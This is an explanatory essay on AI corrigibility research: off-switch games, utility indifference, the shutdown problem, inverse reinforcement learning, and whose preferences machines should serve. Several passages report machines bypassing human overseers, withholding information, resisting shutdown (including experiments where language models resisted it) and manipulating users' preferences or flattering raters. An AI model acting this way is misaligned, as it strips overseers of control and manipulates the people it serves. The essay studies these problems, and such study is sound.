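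Garber and colleagues found a version of the example in which the assistant asks her less often when she knows more. There are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking and ask only about the other, more dangerous kind. Her extra knowledge then lets her stop the one disastrous combination and allow the rest, but only if a question always means the dangerous kind of code. If the assistant asked about everything, she couldn't tell from a question which kind of code it wanted to run.

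The obvious remedy is for the assistant to say which code it has. In the first example, she can then approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant never needs to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. They also show that partial reports are less reliable, by constructing games in which adding a single message takes the machine from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

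In the model, the machine bypasses the human only when doing so serves their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything a person wants, since she might care about keeping control as well as about deleted files. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples. A more worrying result is that telling a person more can make the outcome worse if she relies only on her own information and ignores what she could infer from the machine's question. A machine designed to help her could then have a reason to withhold information.

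### Limited rationality and hard choices

The original game also leaves out how the robot forms its beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other reads the message and acts. Here the human's message is a list of comparisons, for example that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot estimates her tastes from the list and can then serve a new recipe, do nothing or leave the choice to her. She has limited rationality, meaning she sometimes picks the worse of two dishes that are nearly equally good.

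The main results still hold. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a rational human. If the human can make mistakes, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, and an uncertain one defers if its uncertainty is large enough compared with her errors.

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes deferred, even when they calculated this only roughly. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, and name neural networks as an example. The simulation supports the general advice better than it supports the example, because neural networks can also produce probabilities.

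They also consider what happens when answering the robot takes the human some effort. A robot that is certain of her tastes then won't defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational. In the holiday example, the uncertain robot would still ask Anna as long as interrupting her subtracted less than 8 points. After its year of study, it wouldn't ask if the interruption subtracted any points at all.

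Some choices are hard because the options serve different aims. Anna may want a holiday that is both restful and good for her career, and be unable to rank a week on a beach against a week at a conference. In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between such options will look irrational to the robot. She may choose the beach on Monday and the conference on Tuesday, and the robot will treat the reversal as an error. Since a robot defers less to people who make more errors, it could bypass her because she wasn't allowed to say "I can't choose". RLHF usually requires raters to pick one of two answers in the same way, and letting them decline would be an easy improvement.

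### Making a machine indifferent

An older approach tries to make the machine indifferent to whether it is shut down, rather than have it learn from the shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The researchers looked for a utility function that would make a machine shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted the machine to pass this behaviour on to any new systems it built.

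Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the first proposal, which was to pay the machine compensation. Suppose a bottle-making machine expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Its designers add a bonus to the shutdown outcome,

θ = max E[*U*ₓ] − max E[*U*ᵧ] = 100 − 0 = 100,

where *U*ₓ is its ordinary utility function, *U*ᵧ is the one that applies after the button is pressed, and each maximum is over the actions open to the machine. The machine now expects 100 either way and has no reason to fight over the button.

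Indifference has an advantage over uncertainty because it doesn't require the machine to have sensible beliefs about people or a correct objective. In principle, it could still work in a machine with a sign error.

A small incentive can overturn this indifference. Carey considers a simple version in which the machine gets its compensation only once it reaches a point where someone could press the button. If avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, it stays and accepts shutdown. If it can gain slightly by avoiding that point, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else, it will. A much larger bonus doesn't help, because the machine then shuts itself down at once and makes no bottles. *Utility indifference*, an online entry on the approach, concludes that Armstrong's report stated the problem clearly but did not solve it, and Soares and colleagues found no proposal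 that met all their requirements. By contrast, an uncertain robot in the off-switch game has a positive reason to keep its switch working.

Later work has had more success with narrower versions of the problem. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong modified popular reinforcement learning methods so that interruptions during training don't teach a system to avoid them. Q-learning, one of these methods, hardly needs changing, because it rates each action as if the system will act perfectly from then on and leaves out the chance that someone will step in. This gives little evidence about a system that learns about its switch in some other way and plans around it.

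The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved theorems that explain why the general problem is so hard to solve. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise them, a machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. A machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes incomplete preferences as a solution. Someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music doesn't settle on law because a firm offers an extra ten pounds a year. A machine with this kind of gap in its preferences between an early shutdown and a late one wouldn't give anything up to hasten or delay the button press, and a small gain that would break a tie between equally good options wouldn't change that. Whether developers can train such gaps into a capable machine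 is a separate question.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that a machine told to shut down first compares its options by how well they obey that instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the machine would sacrifice its whole task to cut the chance of missing an instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion. Today's language models give these instructions too little priority. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown *more* often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the part of a model's instructions that is supposed to take precedence.

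### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a single decision by a machine whose payoff is the same as the human's. The machine will leave its off switch working if it thinks its plan might do harm and expects the human's correct interventions to do more good than her mistaken ones do harm. She must also know what the machine knows, or be able to learn it from the machine. Asking her must reduce the payoff only slightly, and the machine must have no better way to find out what she wants.

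Most of these conditions become harder to meet as machines grow more capable, because a more capable machine is likely to be surer of its plans, know more that people don't, and have other ways to learn about people. The guarantee is therefore strongest for machines that still have a lot to learn from the person who can switch them off.

The argument is stronger than the objections suggest in one respect, which is that a robot's mistaken belief about a plan does no damage if the robot trusts its owner's judgement completely, asking is free, and it is designed to wait whenever there is a tie. Suppose Anna's robot is sure that the holiday is worth at least +20 when it is really worth −30. If the robot also believes that she never errs, it expects waiting to turn out as well as acting, so it waits. Anna then presses the switch and loses nothing. The drawback is that the robot will also stop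 for a toddler, though that may be acceptable for many machines.

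## Can a machine learn what people want from what they do?

When Anna switches off her robot, it has to work out why. She may dislike its plan, or she may have pressed the wrong button. In assistance games and the off-switch game, the robot starts with a model of how people act on their preferences, which a real machine would have to acquire.

Even if people never made mistakes, their behaviour would leave much about what they want uncertain. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits anything a person might do, because it makes every action equally good. Russell and Andrew Ng acknowledged this ambiguity in 2000, in an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

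Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is better. But suppose Anna always orders the fish from a menu of fish, pasta and steak. A robot that assumes she chooses perfectly learns that fish is her favourite, but not whether she prefers pasta to steak, which it will need to know if the fish runs out. It could find out by watching her order from other menus, but if she can make mistakes, more watching may not help.

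### The chess player who loses

Suppose a chess player makes 39 sound moves and then one that loses the game. Most people would conclude that she wanted to win and blundered, but her moves fit other explanations just as well.

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Well, apart from one blunder |
| To lose | Badly, apart from one success |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that produces these 40 moves |
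| To make exactly these 40 moves | Perfectly |

If a robot saw only the last move, the most natural explanation would be that she wanted to lose and played well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behaviour π is then *p*(*R*). Any behaviour π is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Further observation can't help, because the result holds even if the robot can already predict everything she would do.

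When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes *p* and *R*. Such a program needs only one short extra step to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last two explanations in the table are barely longer than that, because they consist of the 40 moves and a note that she wants nothing, or wants exactly those moves.

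The true explanation of people's behavior is probably longer, because it must describe how people go wrong. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give evidence that the true explanation is longer, but they don't prove it.

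Their result about opposites is firmer and more damaging. Putting a minus sign in front of both a person's wants and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to tell what Anna wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply these. To work out what the chess player wants, the machine would need only to assume that people usually do better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, or that a player who groans and says she missed the bishop probably means it. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

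### A model of noisy choice

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The probability of choosing option *c* is

P(*c*) = e^(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ e^(β*r*(*c*′)),

where *r*(*c*) is the option's reward and the sum runs over all the options. If β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this formula adds as little as possible to the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best reward.

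For two options whose rewards differ by *d*, this means a person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)). The formula is the same as in the off-switch game, except that a larger β now means a more reliable person. Suppose the chess player has one sound move and one bad move on every turn. The sound move is worth 2 more than the bad one if she wants to win, and 2 less if she wants to lose. With β = 1, she makes the sound move 88% of the time if she wants to win and 12% of the time if she wants to lose. If both aims were equally likely at first, the losing move alone gives odds of about 7 to 1 that she wanted to lose. All 40 moves together give odds of about 10³³ to 1 that she wanted to win.

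Noise in Anna's choices can even help the robot. If she usually orders fish, occasionally pasta and hardly ever steak, the robot can rank all three dishes, whereas if she always ordered fish, it couldn't tell which of the other two she preferred.

The model doesn't account for errors that consistently favour one option. Suppose Anna prefers a conference to a beach holiday by 1 unit, but tends to pick whatever is listed first. The travel website always lists the beach first, and she picks it nine times in ten. A robot using the formula with β = 1 infers that the beach is worth 2.2 units more to her than the conference. If she keeps choosing in the same way, the robot becomes more confident in this wrong conclusion.

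### What a wrong model costs

People depart from the formula in many known ways, such as giving too much weight to the near future and overestimating their control over chance events. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified which departures do no harm. If the robot only has to find the best course of action, the noisily rational model works as long as the person's best action is always her most likely one. Anna's habit of picking the first item breaks this condition. If the robot has to rank every course of action correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes perfect choice works only if people do choose perfectly.

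A nearly correct model of how people choose can still give an answer about their preferences that is far from correct, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. For example, someone who slightly prefers the beach might choose it 51% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers the conference might choose the beach 49% of the time. A tiny misreading of their behaviour would swap their preferences, though neither person would lose much. Skalse and Abate's measure of error doesn't reflect how small the loss is, because it compares only how two reward functions rank behaviour.

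Their result about the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, is more troubling. Suppose one candidate reward function gives a person 900 for entering a café and takes away 1,000 one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 when she enters and cancels the gain, so nothing she does could reveal whether the two amounts are part of her reward function. If her discount factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and each visit lowers her total reward by 10. A robot that uses 0.9 to interpret her behaviour and 0.91 to plan could therefore keep her away from cafés she likes.

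Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the real one, no matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. Small errors about what a person's actions lead to can have the same effect. Errors in the discount factor are hard to avoid because researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

These are worst cases among all possible reward functions. A designer could exclude strange ones like the one in the café example, and Skalse and Abate agree that this may help, provided the designer doesn't also exclude the true reward function.

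Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose preferences it gets badly wrong. To do so, however, they have to place her oddities at precisely the actions the robot happens to observe, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under a certain condition,

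average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *D* measures the gap between what the model predicts and what the person actually does, and *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from its best value. Halving the gap halves the largest possible average error. Roughly, the condition requires people to respond to rewards in a consistent direction. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to switch to vanilla.

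Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or too confident of their control, and with ten real people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every test, the inferred reward improved as the model came closer to people's real behaviour.

In each test, though, the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that nobody has shown how often the proof's condition holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

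The two sets of results are compatible. Small errors in the model may do little harm once designers have reduced the problem to a few well-chosen numbers, but they can do much more when the problem is as open-ended as Russell's.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

People also reveal something about their preferences when they write an objective, even if they write the wrong one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, so her objective doesn't mention lava, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into some.

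Inverse reward design has the robot ask why Alice would have written this objective, given the places she had in mind. The probability that she would write a particular objective is proportional to

e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those places).

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what Alice wants from what she wrote. Her test ground had no lava, so an objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. The robot therefore can't infer from her leaving lava out whether she minds it. Similarly, King Midas's wish is good evidence about whether he wants his cups and furniture turned to gold, but hardly any evidence about whether he wants the same for his dinner.

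Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because the possible values average out, as they did in the budget example. If crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 to Alice, a robot that maximises the average takes any short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the likely reward functions, so it goes the long way round.

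In simulations, the robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the objective literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target.

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises. If Alice forgot to mention a pot of gold, the robot would go round that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it would be better to use the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also needs a list of possible reward functions that includes something close to the true one.

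### Corrections, words and unbroken vases

Jeon and colleagues show that a robot can treat many other kinds of behaviour as noisily rational choices. This requires knowing which options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. If Anna switches the robot off, she has chosen what it has done so far, followed by nothing, over what it was about to do. If she says "Do not go over the water", she has chosen the routes that avoid water over the others. If she pushes its arm aside, she has chosen the new path over the old one and over the paths that other pushes would have produced.

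The robot can easily be wrong about which options Anna had. If she doesn't stop the robot because she is in another room, but it thinks she could have pressed the switch, it will take her inaction as approval. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

One action can also suit two goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot thinks A has probability *b*, and assumes that she acts as though she were building alone and never makes a mistake. After she puts a block at the side, its probability for A rises only to

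2*b*/(1 + *b*).

If *b* was 0.2, it is now 0.33, so the robot still builds B. She has no move that would stop it. A robot that expects her to teach, like the one in the soup example, responds to her hint by building A.

The world around people also contains evidence of what they want. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been walking round it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. For each possible reward function, the robot simulates what a person would have done before it arrived and calculates how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now. It then adds the most likely reward function to its instructions. The table compares this robot with one that follows its instructions literally and one that tries to avoid changing things.

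| Situation | Literal robot | Robot that avoids changes | Robot that infers preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the way to a door | Breaks it | Goes round it | Goes round it |
| There are apples in a basket, and the robot has no instructions | Acts arbitrarily | Picks no apples | Picks apples |
| A toy train needs a battery, but the instructions mention only a door | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Replaces the battery |
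| A vase stands where the person would never have walked | Breaks it | Goes round it | Breaks it |

The last row shows a limitation. The person's route never took her near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. In the battery example, the robot also wrongly inferred from a missing battery that she disliked batteries. It still did the right thing, because wanting to use up batteries and wanting the train to run lead to the same behaviour.

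Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of how its small world worked and a list of the features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues had the system learn both the model and the features, and it reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots after seeing a single moment of it. Inferring what people want would be much harder in a city than in a room, because much of a city's condition, such as its morning traffic jams, results from many people's actions without anyone having wanted it.

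### Russell's reply

In his undated slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell says one obvious difficulty is that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed". He is optimistic partly because there are vast amounts of evidence about human behaviour and "human attitudes towards that behavior".

A million more chess games would only help a machine predict moves, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes it can already do perfectly. Evidence about attitudes is more useful, such as commentators calling some moves blunders, players apologising to their teammates, and friends consoling the loser. These reactions are also behaviour, and a player who secretly wanted to lose might fake her disappointment, so the machine still has to assume that people are mostly sincere about their mistakes. But that is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of human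 planning, and few people would dispute it. Russell's reply therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but makes it less threatening, because the theorem only rules out learning without any assumptions and a machine could still learn with modest ones.

Psychology can supply further assumptions by describing the mistakes people tend to make. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a robot made much worse inferences when its model wrongly assumed noisy rationality. A robot that modelled the right type of bias often did much better, even if its estimate of the bias's strength was wrong. But when Shah and others (2019) tried to have machines learn people's biases from demonstrations, they concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

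Language models offer another way to supply the assumptions, because human writing is full of judgements about who blundered and who acted on purpose. An assistance robot could use a model that has learned to predict those judgements to infer that the chess player probably wanted to win. The model would also learn the writers' prejudices about whose choices count as mistakes.

Shared judgements don't help where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Suppose Anna works 80 hours a week and says she wishes she didn't. She may want leisure but lack the will to take it, or want success but feel obliged to complain. Neither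 her timesheets nor other people's opinions of her will show which is true. The robot could ask her, but even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

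## Are preferences the right target, and whose should count?

A machine that knew exactly what Anna wanted might still do her no good by giving it to her. She may want to keep smoking, or to lend her savings to a fraudster she trusts. She may also want things that will never affect her, such as the survival of a coral reef she has no plans to visit. Russell built his proposal on satisfying people's preferences, which is different from giving them good lives, though the two often go together.

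Russell uses "preference" as economists do, to mean whatever a person would choose from a set of options. The summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* notes that he distinguishes this from happiness. A machine that maximised happiness would need some measure of it, and by many measures a person on a steady supply of drugs would score well. If that person would refuse such a life, a machine that serves their preferences has no reason to impose it.

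Russell also wants to avoid an official list of values. In a passage from his book that Noema reprints, he quotes a critic who asked what gives "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" the right to decide what machines should value. His answer is that machines should learn each person's preferences instead. That could take billions of separate models, but Russell points out that Facebook already keeps more than two billion individual profiles. (A profile that predicts clicks is a much smaller thing than a model of which life someone would prefer.)

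Mistaken preferences are the easiest problem for this view. If Anna is allergic to nuts and orders a dish without knowing it contains them, her order is poor evidence of which future she prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a general remedy, which is to aim for what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer.

That remedy fails when circumstances have shaped what a person cares about. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum observed that people adapt their preferences to what is available. A woman whose village never sent girls to school may not want an education, and a machine that only satisfied her wants would never suggest one. Asking what she would want if better informed gives no clear answer, because an education would change her values as well as her knowledge.

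Malicious preferences cause trouble when a machine adds people's preferences together. Suppose 20 people would each gain 1 unit from watching a man being humiliated, and he would lose 10. Humiliating him would then raise the total by 10. The economist John Harsanyi, whose theory Russell uses, proposed leaving sadism, envy and malice out of the sum. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals as an open problem, along with goods that people value only because they have more of them than their neighbours.

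Leaving malice out is sensible, but deciding what counts as malice requires a moral judgement that doesn't come from the preferences themselves. Russell made such a judgement when he told Noema that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time". Simply adding up utilities can't guarantee that right, because enough believers with strong enough feelings would outweigh one life.

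### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target altogether. One of them, Micah Carroll, has worked with Russell at Berkeley on preferences that change.

Some critics argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options leaves out. Suppose two colleagues both prefer the train to the plane, one because of the climate and the other because she is afraid of flying. A machine that knows only their rankings can't predict which of them would welcome an electric plane. On this view, preferences are useful evidence about what people value, but a machine shouldn't treat them as the goal.

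Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. It helps her understand the options in a hard choice without pretending to know which is best, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models roughly this way, because the people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

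The best reply is that much of this ideal is an assistance game with limits added. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the assistant's uncertainty, and they accept that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Norms also need a test, because some are bad. One norm, held for centuries, was that a good servant never questioned the master. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many norms are oppressive, and would test them by asking whether everyone affected could reasonably accept them. That question is hard to answer without knowing what those people want from their lives.

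Norms seem to be better instructions than preferences for a machine with a settled role, but they help less with the machines Russell worries about, which could act in ways no existing role covers.

### Is there a utility function to learn?

The robot in an assistance game assumes that the person has a utility function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice".

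The objection draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function can compare any two outcomes. But in an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone has to choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. If Berlin was right, a robot trying to estimate how she weighs freedom against comfort is estimating something that doesn't exist.

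Spizzirri adds that machines change the world in which people formed their concepts. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent before doing anything important. After years of friendly help, users trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets their consent in the original sense, but that consent no longer protects them as it used to.

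A robot can be uncertain about what people want without assuming that they can rank every option. Benavoli and colleagues extend assistance games to people whose preferences have gaps. One standard way to represent a gap is to give a person several utility functions and say that she prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on all of them. If emigrating scores 5 and staying scores 3 on one function, but emigrating scores 2 and staying scores 6 on another, the robot has no ranking to act on and should leave the choice to her.

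Spizzirri anticipates this reply, arguing that the machine must eventually act, and then it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which becomes impractical if it asks every time. That is true, but people who make decisions for others have the same three options. A machine could ask about choices that are important or hard to reverse, and choose arbitrarily in minor cases, such as between two acceptable restaurants.

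Spizzirri also says the trap applies only when a specification stops updating. An assistance game keeps updating, so it partly escapes the trap. But the robot updates its probabilities over a fixed list of possible preferences, and if every entry on that list equates "yes" with consent, no evidence will teach the robot to distinguish a free "yes" from a cultivated one. The objection is therefore a deeper version of the problem of missing features, which led a delivery robot with no concept of flowers to drive over the flower bed.

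### When the machine can change what people want

A program that recommends videos can get clicks by finding what Ben likes or by changing what he likes. If his mild interest in politics produces 5 clicks for every 100 videos and a taste for outrage would produce 20, a program that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cultivate that taste.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell claims that programs built to maximise clicks on social media have already learned to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He adds that this "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism".

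The reasoning is sound for a program that plans over a long period, but the claim about real platforms is much less certain. Russell supports it with a magazine article he co-wrote rather than a measurement. Some recommendation programs optimize only for the next click, so their objective doesn't reward later changes in users' tastes, although they may still cause such changes by accident. To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that users became more predictable, that the program caused this, and that it learned to do so because the change produced more clicks.

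Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the theory more rigorous in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper Russell co-wrote. In their model, a person's reward function can change, and the machine's actions affect how it changes. They consider the simple case in which only one change is possible and it is permanent. They prove that a machine that adds up the person's rewards as she feels them will bring the change about if it plans far enough ahead and the average long-run reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it.

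Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gains a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a program that plans over a short period favours it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also see a risk in RLHF, because people rate an answer after reading it, so a model can flatter them into rating the answer more highly. They regard clickbait and flattery as documented cases of bad influence that fit their theory. But their examples are simplified, and they leave tests with real human data to future work.

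### Eight rules and two stories

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which self a machine should serve when a person changes. They use the example of a program that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob is a believer in the next round if the program shows him the theories, and his ordinary self otherwise. His two selves value the program's actions differently.

| | Show the theories | Do nothing |
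|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose there are three rounds and Bob starts as his ordinary self. The next table compares always showing the theories with never showing them.

| Rule | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Judge each round by Bob as he is at the time | Shows them (100 against 30) |
| Judge every round by Bob as he ends up | Shows them (300 against 30) |
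| Judge every round by Bob as he started | Nothing (30 against −300) |
| Judge by Bob as he would have been without the program | Nothing (30 against −300) |
| Judge each round by Bob at the time, but never alter how he would have developed | Nothing |
| Look only one round ahead | Nothing (10 against −100) |
| Judge by one self that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| Act only if no possible self would be worse off than with an inactive program | Nothing |

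The first two rules turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while most of the others seem to protect him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the program arrives, judging by his first self or looking one round ahead will keep him that way.

The same numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a fitness program can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Each rule gives the same answer for Diana as for Bob, so the rules that protected him would stop the program from nudging her. If Bob should be left alone and Diana encouraged, no rule based only on these numbers is right about both. Designers can choose ordinary Bob and energetic Diana as the selves to serve, but then they have made the judgement that the rule was supposed to make. Carroll and colleagues are unsure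 whether Diana should be nudged, since doing so against her wishes may be paternalistic.

Serving the first self can also make a person miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A machine that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

A partial reply is that preferences, as Russell uses the term in *Human Compatible*, extend "arbitrarily far into the future", so ordinary Bob can already object to a future in which he becomes a believer. This protects him, but it also lets whichever self meets the machine first veto later selves, including wiser ones. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, and usually do so acceptably, without a theory of how to do it.

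### Adding up many people

Russell rejects the simplest answer to whose preferences should count, which is the machine's owner's. In a passage quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a robot that attends only to its owner, Harriet, and asks what happens if she "doesn't give a fig for the preferences of others". The review objects to his ruling out loyal machines, arguing that laws already restrain loyal employees and could restrain loyal machines too. But employees also have consciences, whereas a machine that cared only about Harriet would use any harmful method the law had failed to forbid.

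For a machine that serves everyone, Russell's starting point is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the usual rules of consistency for choices among gambles. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the machine does too. If everyone holds the same beliefs about what will happen, the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum,

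*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U*₁ is the first person's utility, *w*₁ is the fixed weight it gets, and so on. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who had an equal chance of turning out to be any of these people would choose the option with the highest average utility.

Russell told Noema that a machine maximising such a sum would respect cultural differences automatically. It would follow the preferences of people in China when its action affected only them, and those of Americans when its action affected only Americans. When an action affects both groups and they disagree, someone has to make trade-offs, whether that is a machine, the United Nations or a company.

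The theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 makes his wishes count ten times as much in the sum but changes none of his choices, so his behaviour can't reveal which scale is right. Giving everyone's best outcome a 1 and everyone's worst a 0 would set a common scale, but it would treat a person with mild tastes like a person in agony. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from every resource that maximising the sum means giving it everything. People do make some comparisons with confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think one person's severe illness should count for more than another's annoyance at wearing a mask. A machine could adopt judgements like this, but they are further moral assumptions.

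Adding up people's reported preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five neighbours rate a proposed wheelchair ramp on a scale from −10 to +10. Two would gain 8 each, and three would lose 2 each because of the building work. If everyone answers honestly, the total is +10 and the ramp gets built. If everyone reports the most extreme score on their side, the total is −10 and the ramp doesn't get built. The sum then works like a majority vote and no longer reflects how much each person cares.

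It is hard to stop people from misrepresenting their preferences to a robot that serves several of them. Allan Gibbard proved that, when there are three or more possible outcomes and chance plays no part, any procedure that doesn't make one person a dictator sometimes rewards strategic behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Hadfield-Menell, Critch and Russell, explores a way round the problem. Several people first work for their own benefit while a robot watches, and the robot then works for all of them. If people earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves, they do best by working honestly. For example, if Ben earns 10 from the work he likes and 6 from pretending to have other tastes, pretending benefits him only if he gets more than 4 extra from the robot. A robot that does nearly all the work could easily provide that much, so this protection is likely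 to weaken as machines become more useful.

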